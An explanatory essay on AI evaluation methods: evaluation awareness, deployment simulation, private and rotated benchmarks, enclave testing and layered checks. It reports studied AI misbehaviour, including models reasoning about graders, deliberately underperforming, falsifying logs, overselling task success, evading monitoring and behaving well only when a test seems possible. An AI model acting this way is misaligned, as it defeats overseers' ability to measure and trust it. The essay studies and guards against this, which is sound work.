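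A model may notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### How training can teach a model to think about its grader

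Training on scenarios that resemble evaluations can teach a model what tests look like. A model can also develop the habit of thinking about graders during training unrelated to safety tests.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fix a program is metagaming if it wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer. This counts as metagaming even if the model doesn't decide whether it is in training, evaluation or real use, and even if it is wrong about what the grader rewards.

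OpenAI's o3 went through a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. Across successive versions from this stretch, the share of safety-test answers in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but the broader habit of metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in settings where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

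Incentives seem to affect how much a model reasons about being evaluated. In one test, researchers told the model that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, and its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. When they said that a low score would block deployment, this reasoning did not increase. The model did not behave better where the reasoning increased. In the test of this kind that the researchers tracked most closely, misbehaviour fluctuated and ended up near where it began.

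Later safety training had opposite effects in two tests. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and visible metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about the grader. In the test with questions and a threatened deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%.

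Remarks about graders do not prove that a model is trying to please them, but the model's behaviour changed too. As training went on, it more often searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. A more direct test would teach versions from different stages of training that the grader rewards one behaviour and the users want another, then check which behaviour each version chooses.

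Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming may be generally useful for earning reward, so heavy reinforcement learning could select for it in any sufficiently capable model. If so, more varied training may not reduce it, because variety favours strategies that work across many environments.

Suppose a habit's odds grow by 1% each time it earns extra reward in an update. After 1,000 updates in one environment, the odds of a trick that works only there grow about 21,000-fold, and so do the odds of a general habit of working out what the scorer rewards. If the developer instead spreads the 1,000 updates over 100 environments, each environment's trick is rewarded in only ten updates and its odds grow by about 10%, while the general habit is still rewarded in all 1,000.

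Variety in training favours both looking for the grader and reading the refund policy carefully, because both are general habits. Training separates them only where the scorer and the policy disagree, and there it rewards following the scorer. This complicates the earlier finding that optimising on several benchmarks produces more general repairs. Variety discourages narrow tricks, but it can't stop a model from learning to look for the grader, and it makes it more important to fix errors that all the scorers share.

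### Making tests realistic

One response is to remove clues that can give a test away. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points to inconsistent data and tool responses. If the shop's test assistant looks up an order and finds a kettle delivered before the customer bought it, the impossible dates are good evidence of a test. OpenAI recommends that evaluations of long-running agents also match real deployment in their mix of tasks and duration.

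A model can also pick up clues that it is being tested from its pretraining data. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering out details of particular evaluations, training environments and oversight mechanisms. The arguments for this are mostly conceptual so far, and filtering would do little about clues in the test itself.

Even a very realistic test may not expose a model with hidden bad aims. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, describe such a model that behaves well whenever a test is possible and misbehaves only when it is sure that it is in real use. Removing the signs of a test would not be enough to expose it, because it would also have to see convincing signs of deployment before it misbehaved. They suggest making deployment look more like a test, so that the model is never sure. An evaluator can also build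 the test out of real deployment.

### Deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method of this kind, called deployment simulation. It starts with real conversations from a model that is already in use, with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and the candidate model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and a grader for each known kind estimates how common it is. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on the model's real conversations to check the forecast.

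If a model sees exactly the same thing in a test as it would in real use, it has no basis for behaving differently in the test. Williams and colleagues found that the replayed conversations came close to matching real use. Copies of GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, about the same share as for real conversations. Metagaming appeared in 0.08% of replayed conversations and 0.12% of real ones, compared with 62% in a set of tests for scheming and 76% in tests that tempt a model to cheat on its task.

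They tested the forecasts on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, although the method included an improvement made after that model's release. They compared the method mainly with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

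| Kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether the rate would rise or fall | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 (Challenging Prompts) |
| Closer to the real GPT-5.4 rate than Challenging Prompts | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Closer to the real GPT-5.4 rate than assuming no change | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones, which is close enough to tell a common problem from a rare one but too rough for a strict limit. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4's rates would match its predecessor's. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, so the simulation was most valuable for those that did change.

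The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay system and the real product, and they estimate that with a perfect match the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Although the method underestimated how often calculator hacking occurred, a retrospective test showed that the audit would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in the period, and one case is too few to estimate reliably how often the audit would miss one.

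Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world. A candidate model must not send real emails or delete real files during a test, so another model has to simulate the results of its actions. The researchers tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might still spot the simulation, though they also strengthened the judge along the way.

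The forecasts have other limits:

- **The sample leaves out some uses.** The ChatGPT data excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models.
- **Old conversations cannot show new uses.** If the refund shop gives its assistant the power to issue vouchers, last month's conversations contain no requests for them.
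- **The graders may miss deception.** For many kinds of misconduct they depend on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal its intentions.
- **Rare disasters need enormous samples.** A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The last limit also applies to the model that Brazilek and Ornament describe. Replayed conversations contain real signs of deployment, but few offer the kind of opportunity that such a model would wait for. Evaluators therefore still need invented scenarios to test for rare and severe harms, even though a model can recognise those scenarios more easily.

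The refund shop could easily use the method for common failures. It could take 2,000 recent conversations, have the new assistant write the next reply in each, and check the replies against the policy. At a failure rate of 3%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.75 percentage points. Order look-ups should return what they would have returned on the day of the original conversation, and any refunds should be fake. After release, the shop should check a new sample the same way to see how accurate the estimate was.

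### Evaluators without production data

An outside evaluator usually can't get a developer's conversations. Williams and colleagues tried replacing them with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

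Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. For misconduct that the graders normally judge using that reasoning, removing it increased the average error from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. An outsider can therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common, but can't reliably rank two similar models. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may work less well for other companies' models, and nobody has shown that a similar public collection would work for agents.

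Another option is to study real use after release, when models have no test to recognise, though the results come too late to inform the decision to release them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the independent research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, agents seriously evaded monitoring or review in 1.9% of sessions and seriously oversold their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%, so a failure rate can depend heavily on whose work the evaluator samples. The data also can't be used to rank models, because each model handled different sessions.

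## Hiding and rotating test content

Keeping prompts secret stops a model from practising the answers, though the model can still recognise a test. Practice can make a large difference to scores. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an informal 2023 trial in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

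Hidden tests also become less secret with use, because each use may reveal something about the test to the developer through logged prompts or published scores. Evaluators therefore also rotate tests, replacing the content on a schedule so that whatever developers learned about the old content becomes less useful.

### What to hide and what to publish

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the prompts, the answer key, the rule for marking answers right or wrong, and the formula that turns the results into a score. The design consists of a description of what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. They argue for keeping the content private and making the design public. If the refund shop tells its developers that it tests for invented refund rules, including rules about gifts, they can make the assistant less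 likely to invent such rules. Giving them the 400 prompts would let them fix the answers to those prompts without fixing the general problem.

The College Board keeps secret the live questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Similarly, NIST, the US standards agency, runs vendors' face recognition algorithms on images that the vendors never see. It often keeps the images secret even after the evaluation, but it publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of problems such as demographic bias. In 2026 NIST started a programme that tests AI models on hidden data in a similar closed environment, beginning with image analysis.

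Test content is harder to keep secret when testing language models than when testing students or face recognition software. A student remembers only a few questions, and NIST runs the vendor's software itself. But an evaluator usually reaches a leading language model through the developer's servers, which receive the full text of every prompt. The developer may log those prompts, and they may unintentionally end up in training data.

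Truong and colleagues would also keep the scoring rule private. They point to Chatbot Arena, where the prompts change constantly but everyone knows how votes become ratings, so providers can optimise for the ratings. That is a good reason to hide details a developer could exploit, such as the phrases an automatic scorer looks for. But outsiders can't check a completely hidden scorer for mistakes, so the evaluator should at least publish how often the scorer disagrees with careful human judges.

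### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't rerun a private test or look at the prompts a model failed. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, only the evaluator can notice, so readers have to trust the evaluator's competence as well as its honesty.

An evaluator is harder to trust when it has other business with the developers. Scale AI runs the SEAL leaderboards, which use private prompts, and also supplies training data to AI companies. Truong and colleagues warn that the training data and the prompts may contain similar tasks. A client's model could then gain an advantage even if no test prompts leaked. SEAL shares its methodology and blocks models that may have seen its prompts before, but neither measure addresses this problem.

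Stanford's HELM takes the opposite approach and publishes nearly all its prompts, model outputs and scoring code, so anyone can find its errors but also train on it. People who favour full openness accept this risk of contamination and would deal with it by continually adding new tests.

An evaluator can get some of the benefits of openness while keeping the live test private. It can let an outside auditor inspect the prompts under a confidentiality agreement, and it can publish prompts it no longer uses. Publishing old prompts also has a drawback, since developers can use them to infer what the next ones will probably look like.

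### AILuminate's practice and official tests

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a safety benchmark that already combines public design with private prompts. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Each prompt gets one reply, and a group of specialised models judges whether the reply violates a published standard. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lists four ways to run it:

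| Test | Prompts | Scorer | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, openly licensed | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 for practice | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 for practice | MLCommons' private scorer | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private scorer | Yes |

MLCommons designed the practice and official prompts to be statistically equivalent, which makes them parallel forms, meaning different items with the same specification and difficulty. If a developer tries twenty versions on the practice prompts and submits the best one, the official score won't include the luck that helped that version win.

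MLCommons says developers can use the practice tests to bring a system into line with the benchmark. An official grade therefore shows how a system handles this type of prompt after its developer has had the chance to prepare. It is weaker evidence of how the system handles hazards outside the 12 categories or attackers who adapt. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades, but safety fell for every model tested with jailbreak prompts.

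The companies being graded also help write the standard. Staff from Google, Meta and NVIDIA are among the contributors to the 2025 paper, and the working group makes its design decisions by consensus. Their involvement brings in expertise, and because the standard is public, outsiders can check it for anything that favours these companies. MLCommons restricts the prompts more tightly than the standard, and did not share them broadly within the working group.

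AILuminate is also unusual in that its builders planned for it to become less useful over time. MLCommons (2026) reports that BenchRisk, a framework that scores benchmarks on how they might mislead people, gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5 across 26 benchmarks. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the paper behind it, states that an earlier MLCommons benchmark inspired the framework and that many of the failure modes it covers came from work on AILuminate. The high score therefore mostly shows that AILuminate addresses problems its builders already knew about.

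Throughout 2026 MLCommons has been building a system to replace prompts from a reserve. The system will replace a prompt when measurements show that it has stopped working, for example because it no longer distinguishes safer systems from less safe ones, rather than on a fixed schedule. After each change, it will recheck the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, then request new prompts to fill any gaps. This is sensible, but removing every prompt that all systems pass, whether they learned the prompt itself or solved the underlying problem, makes the test harder over time, so scores could worsen even if products do not.

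MLCommons arranges approved accounts so that it can run thousands of harmful prompts without triggering a provider's abuse detection, but these accounts also let the provider tell which requests come from the test.

### Testing a model without showing its maker the prompts

According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), usually either the evaluator sends its prompts to the developer or the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and companies guard them closely.

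Google and several partners tried to avoid both in 2026. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts from the reserve, which no model had ever processed. The test ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company renting it out can't read the data. The procedure has four steps:

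1. One party rents the enclave and loads software that both have agreed on.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party checks this against the fingerprint it expects, and sends nothing if they differ.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the evaluator uploads the encrypted prompts. Each party must approve the code before it can run.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

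The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review take more effort than the computing does.

The pilot gave weaker protection than its name suggests. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker do not collude against the user. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint report. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so the evaluators could not fully inspect or restrict it. AVERI, the research institute that handled the AILuminate prompts, knew about these weaknesses and accepted them.

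The pilot still improves on ordinary access because it makes accidental leakage much less likely. But a developer determined to cheat would have more room to do so than the word "cryptographic" implies. Using another company's cloud would help, but then Google would have to trust that company with its model. The method also needs to work on models that are far larger than Flash Lite and require many machines.

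### When to announce a test and when to keep it secret

Even if no prompt leaks, developers prepare for what they expect. The economist Edward Lazear analysed this in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), starting with police patrols. Drivers slow down only where there are police if they know which stretches of road are patrolled. If they don't know, they compare the benefit of speeding with the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting a patrol. Secret patrols can therefore make everyone slow down everywhere, but if patrols are too rare or fines too small, no one slows down at all.

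Suppose the refund shop pays a contractor to maintain its assistant. Customer problems fall into 20 families, and the shop can test four of them before each release. The contractor loses £5,000 for each tested family that the assistant fails. If the shop picks the families at random, neglecting one costs the contractor £1,000 on average (a one-in-five chance of losing £5,000).

| Cost of fixing a family | Fixed if the four are secret | Fixed if the shop announces the four |
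|---|---|---|
| £800 | 20 | 4 |
| £1,200 | 0 | 4 |

Secrecy is much better in the first case and worse in the second. At £1,200, the shop could announce the four families or test five in secret. Testing five in secret would raise the average cost of neglect to £1,250, so the contractor would fix all 20. Announcing is also right when one problem matters far more than the others. The shop should say that it will always test for leaks of payment details, and hide only the prompts.

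Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), studied a related case, in which the agent knows what counts but not how much each part counts. Suppose the contractor has ten days, which would earn 12 points if spent only on tone or 10 if spent only on accuracy. If the contractor knows that both count equally, it will spend all ten days on tone, for an overall score of 6. If instead a coin toss will decide afterward which one counts, ten days on tone earn either 12 or nothing. Splitting the days evenly earns 6 or 5, which is slightly less on average, but a cautious contractor will accept that to avoid the zero, and the shop gets some work on accuracy.

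This depends on the contractor disliking risk. As Truong and colleagues summarise the result, hidden weights can beat the best transparent scheme when the agent is risk-averse and knows better than the principal which tasks it finds easier. A developer preparing one major release has more reason to hedge than one that can release another version next month. The agent may also want higher pay for bearing the added uncertainty.

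Secrecy has other drawbacks. Truong and colleagues review work showing that a hidden rule can give less accurate results than an open one if its designer does not know what people believe about the rule. They also review work finding that groups can pool their results to infer a hidden rule, which helps some groups more than others. Large AI developers that test many models would have a similar advantage over small ones.

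### A repeated game between an evaluator and a developer

The same team treats rotation mathematically. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, describe an evaluator who wants a model to do well on everything that matters to society but knows only some of the relevant tasks. The developer may know others. A task can be a single prompt or a whole benchmark. Write f(θ) for the score of model θ on task f, and μ(f) for the share of society's interest that the task deserves. The evaluator wants to maximise

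U(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ)

The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks. The developer then picks a model, and finally the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any incomplete set, there are cases where the top-scoring model is not the best one for society. This can happen with just one omitted task, if the task matters enough and a different model does much better on it. The proof establishes only that failures are possible, and a published set that covers nearly everything important may do little harm.

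Now suppose the evaluator draws a single task at random from a private collection. The developer does not know what is in the collection, so its best response is to maximise the average score over what it believes might be there. Let p(f) be the weight that the developer's belief gives to each task. The loss to society is then at most

4B × TV(μ, p), where TV(μ, p) = ½ Σ |μ(f) − p(f)|

B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. If scores are percentages, B is at most 100 points. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs are from what matters. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they have nothing in common.

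The developer's model is the best possible under the weights p, so society can lose only through tasks where μ and p differ, and the loss on each of those is at most B. This argument gives a constant of 2B, tighter than the published 4B. If gift problems deserve 20% of the weight and the contractor gives them 10%, spreading the other 10% over the remaining tasks, TV is 0.1. The loss is then at most 0.4B under the published bound, or 0.2B with the tighter constant.

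Drawing prompts at random helps here because it keeps the developer unsure of what the evaluator can test. Even if the shop has no prompts about gifts, a contractor who thinks it might have some will still work on gift questions. If the contractor correctly guesses that there are none, drawing at random gives them no reason to work on those questions.

### Four rounds with 1,000 tasks

A score from one task is too noisy to use, so the evaluator draws k tasks in each round. The score's standard error is then about σ/√k, where σ is how widely the model's scores vary from task to task. But the developer sees the tasks after each round and learns what the evaluator tends to ask. After t rounds it has seen m = kt tasks. If there are N tasks in all and the developer's initial beliefs were exactly right, its new beliefs give a weight of m/(m + N) to what it has seen, and the rest to what it believed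 before. The bound on society's loss becomes

4B × m/(m + N)

For 1,000 tasks and four rounds, the choice of k has these effects:

| Tasks per round | Tasks seen | Upper bound on the loss | Standard error of each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.15B | 0.32σ |
| 50 | 200 | 0.67B | 0.14σ |

If scores typically vary by 20 points from task to task, the standard error is 6.3 points with ten tasks and 2.8 points with 50. Using more tasks makes the score steadier but reveals more of the test content.

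The actual loss may be lower than these bounds. It can never exceed B, so a bound is uninformative once it reaches B, which happens when the number of tasks the developer has seen reaches a third of the pool's size. With a pool of 1,000 tasks, that is round 7 at 50 tasks a round, or round 34 at ten. The tighter constant would halve both bounds in the table and keep them informative for three times as long. However, a real developer's initial beliefs won't be exactly right, which adds a loss that the formula leaves out.

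The model also assumes that developers see every task once the evaluator has used it. An enclave could prevent this by revealing only the score to the developer. Hiding prompts during the test and rotating them afterwards therefore work well together.

### Why new prompts from the same source are not enough

Suppose the shop creates 50 new prompts every month with the same generator, which never produces any about gifts. Nobody outside the evaluation team sees a prompt before the test, and no prompt appears twice. Even so, after a year the contractor has noticed that gifts never come up and has stopped working on them. The scores stay accurate for the problems the shop tests, but customers who ask about gifts get worse answers.

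*Strategic Evaluation* describes this as the developer learning the distribution that the tasks come from. Truong and colleagues think this explains why benchmarks with regularly updated questions can succeed at first and run into limits later. One of their examples is LiveBench, which White and colleagues launched in 2024. It takes new questions from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and marks the answers automatically. A model can't have memorised a competition held after its training, but its developer can still train it on thousands of older competition problems of the same type.

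To counter this, the evaluator has to change the kinds of task it draws. In the paper's model, the evaluator finds a gap in the test each round, and larger gaps are easier to find. It then moves a share ρ of the test's weight to the missing task and others like it. This multiplies the influence of the original selection by 1 − ρ each round, so that influence halves in about seven rounds if ρ is 10% and about three if ρ is 20%. Some error remains because each correction concentrates on one area.

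Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and eight underlying skills, four of them unknown to the evaluator. The loss peaked and then fell with correction, but kept growing without it, and grew faster with larger samples. The worst results came from showing many tasks and correcting slowly, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks operate by default. The simulated developer was a formula that always responded optimally, so real developers would probably exploit the gaps more slowly.

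The paper also gives a rule for sample size, roughly k = σ√(ρN). With 1,000 tasks, 10% correction and scores that vary by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule yields three tasks per round. The standard error would then be 17 percentage points, too imprecise for most release decisions. The sample is this small because the rule treats a unit of squared error as no worse than a unit of lost alignment. An evaluator should first decide how precise a score it needs, then use the smallest sample that provides it.

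Finding gaps takes information from outside the test. The shop can read complaints, check its prompts against a list of customer problems, and see whether its ranking of versions changes when it leaves out some of the prompts. Filling the gaps also takes work. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

### How published scores reveal a hidden test

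A developer can learn about a hidden test from scores alone. Suppose the test has 400 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random. Most will score close to 50%. The developer then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half and takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 65%.

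Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015) and proposed a leaderboard that resists it. The rule, which they call the Ladder, has three steps:

1. Choose a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden test, and compare it with the best score published so far.
3. If it is better by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

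Here is how the shop's contractor would see six versions of the assistant:

| Version | Failure rate on the hidden prompts | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00% | 6% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 6% |
| 3 | 4.75% | 5% |
| 4 | 5.00% | 5% |
| 5 | 3.75% | 4% |
| 6 | 3.25% | 4% |

The contractor can't tell that version 2 was slightly better than version 1, so it can't combine many tiny lucky improvements. Over 100 submissions, the published column would contain at most about 31 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Exact failure rates on 400 prompts could contain as many as 865 bits.

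Blum and Hardt proved that the best score the Ladder publishes stays close to the truth even if each submission depends on all the earlier results. For n items and k submissions, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 12,000 items and 100 submissions, this bound is about ten percentage points, ignoring constants, which is far too loose to certify a low failure rate. The Ladder did much better than this worst case on submissions from a real Kaggle competition. Blum and Hardt also gave a version that sets its own step size.

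The Ladder suits public rankings, in which only the best result matters. It is a poor tool for monitoring safety, because it doesn't show when a new version is worse. Version 4 in the table failed more often than version 3, but the published rate did not change. The evaluation team should always see the exact results.

### Checking practice scores against a hidden set

Thresholdout works better for a developer who needs regular feedback. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). It uses one set of items that the developer can see and another that stays hidden, and it draws on the hidden set only when the results on the two sets disagree.

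Suppose the shop has a practice set and a hidden set. It picks a threshold for how far apart the two failure rates may be, and a budget for how many times it will reveal a hidden result. For each version:

1. Work out the failure rate on both sets.
2. Add a little random noise to the threshold and to the comparison, so that the contractor can't find out exactly where the limit is.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, report the practice rate. The contractor learns only that the hidden set roughly agrees.
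4. If the gap is above it, report the hidden rate with some noise added, subtract one from the budget and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering and write a new hidden set.

The noise makes each answer depend very little on any one hidden item, so even a long series of answers reveals little about the hidden items. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this using 10,000 meaningless attributes and random labels, where no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and an ordinary hidden set. The resulting classifier scored about 63% on that hidden set. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

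The method needs a large hidden set. With 400 prompts in each set and a true failure rate of 3%, the two rates will often differ by more than a point by chance, so the shop would need a threshold of perhaps three or four points. It would miss a version that fails 3% of practice prompts and 5% of hidden ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, as in AILuminate, chance differences are about 0.2 points, and the threshold could be below one point.

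Neither method protects prompts that a provider has logged or stops a developer from learning what kinds of tasks the test contains. They also may not be worth the trouble for a very large test if nobody trains on its results, since image classification benchmarks held up well under years of ordinary reuse.

### Keeping rotated scores comparable

Rotating prompts makes failure rates harder to compare over time. If the shop's failure rate rises after it replaces half its prompts, either the assistant has become worse or the new prompts are harder.

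Exam boards compare scores from different versions of a test by using anchor items, which are questions that appear in both the old test and the new one. For example, the January and April versions of a red-team suite could share 200 anchor prompts and each have 200 others.

| | January version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 200 anchors | 10% | 8% |
| Failures on the other 200 | 10% | 15% |
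| Overall | 10% | 11.5% |

The April version did slightly better on the shared anchor prompts, so its worse overall rate must be due to harder new prompts. January's other prompts were about as difficult as the anchors, so the April version would probably have failed about 8% of them. Exam boards make this adjustment with a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty, which is more precise but follows the same logic.

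Anchors are less reliable when failures are rare. In this example, the two versions failed 20 and 16 anchors, a difference that could easily be luck. The shop can be fairly confident that April's prompts are harder, but not that the assistant has improved.

Anchors are also the prompts most likely to leak, because the evaluator uses them longest. If the April version had learned the anchors and failed only 4% of them, the calculation would rate the new prompts as extremely hard and give the version an adjusted failure rate of 4%. Leaked anchors therefore distort the adjusted score for the whole test, including prompts that nobody has seen.

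The evaluator can replace the anchors gradually. LiveBench describes a plan to refresh the whole test about every six months. If a sixth of the questions change each month, tests three months apart still share half their questions, which can serve as anchors. Tests six months apart share none, so comparing them requires linking them through a test in between. Each link adds error. If the errors are independent, four links have twice the error of one.

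*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's shopping does. The paper suggests keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a live set from newly disclosed vulnerabilities and current competitions. The evaluator should report results on the two sets separately. A model that improves only on the stable set may just have become familiar with old problems.

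Evaluators of AI can also test an old model on new prompts, whereas an exam board can't bring back last year's students with their memories unchanged. The shop can run its January version on the April prompts. If the January version fails 18% of them and the April version fails 15%, the shop can compare the two rates without anchors because both versions faced the same prompts. This works only while the old model remains available, so an outside evaluator should use a model whose weights it can keep. Running that model on its own machines also keeps the new prompts private.

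AILuminate's grades already use a comparison of this kind. According to MLCommons, a system earns "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating replies as a reference system. Suppose new prompts raise the reference system's violation rate from 2% to 3% and another system's from 1.5% to 2.25%. The ratio stays at 0.75, so the grade doesn't change. The top grade, "Excellent", instead requires a violation rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 replies out of 12,000. Harder prompts would make that grade harder to earn even if the reference system's violation rate also rose.

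MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* therefore allow comparisons only between official results from the same version and language. Once MLCommons starts replacing individual prompts, it will have to decide how many replacements make a new version. If it allows too many before changing the version, companies will compare scores from different tests, but if every replacement makes a new version, buyers will seldom be able to compare a new system with last year's.

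## Layers of independent checks

No single check catches every bad model, so developers run several and release a model only if it passes them all. This can work well, but only if the checks miss different things. Checks are independent if their errors do not come from the same data, model, people or incentives.

### What several checks can achieve

Suppose three checks each let through 10% of models that have a fault serious enough to stop their release. If one check letting a model through doesn't change the chance that another will, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of these models will pass all three.

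Now suppose that 5% of bad models fall into a blind spot that all three checks share. Each check still misses 10% overall, so outside the blind spot it misses about 5.3%, and the three together miss almost nothing there. But they all miss everything inside it. Together they let through 5.01% of bad models, fifty times as many as before. In general, if k checks each miss a fraction m of bad models, and a fraction c falls into their shared blind spot, the fraction that gets past all of them is

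c + (1 − c) × [(m − c)/(1 − c)]ᵏ

| Number of checks | No shared blind spot | 1% blind spot | 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |

A fourth check with the same 5% blind spot would leave the last figure at 5.0%. A crude check that missed half of all bad models would cut it to 2.5%, provided its misses were independent of the blind spot. Adding a crude check of a different kind can therefore help more than adding another good check that shares the blind spot.

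The refund shop could easily build layers that aren't independent, for example by having the same AI judge score its red-team suite, a hidden suite and a replay of old conversations. If the judge doesn't count "I'm sure we can sort out your money" as a promise, an assistant that has drifted towards that phrase will pass all three.

The rule for combining the verdicts matters too. Suppose the three checks really are independent, and each also wrongly fails 5% of good models.

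| Rule | Bad models released | Good models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Use one check | 10% | 5% |
| Release if at least two of three pass the model | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Release only if all three pass it | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Blocking a release when any check fails gives the best protection, but it stops one good model in seven, and after several false alarms a team will be tempted to overrule the next one. Averaging the results is worse than either rule, because a very good score on one check can hide a failure on another. Ulurmak and Kurban also want capability, behaviour under attack and the developer's disclosures reported separately instead of merged into one safety score.

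### Separately written programs

Software engineers tried to build reliability this way long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Advocates of the method usually assumed that the programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They did not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

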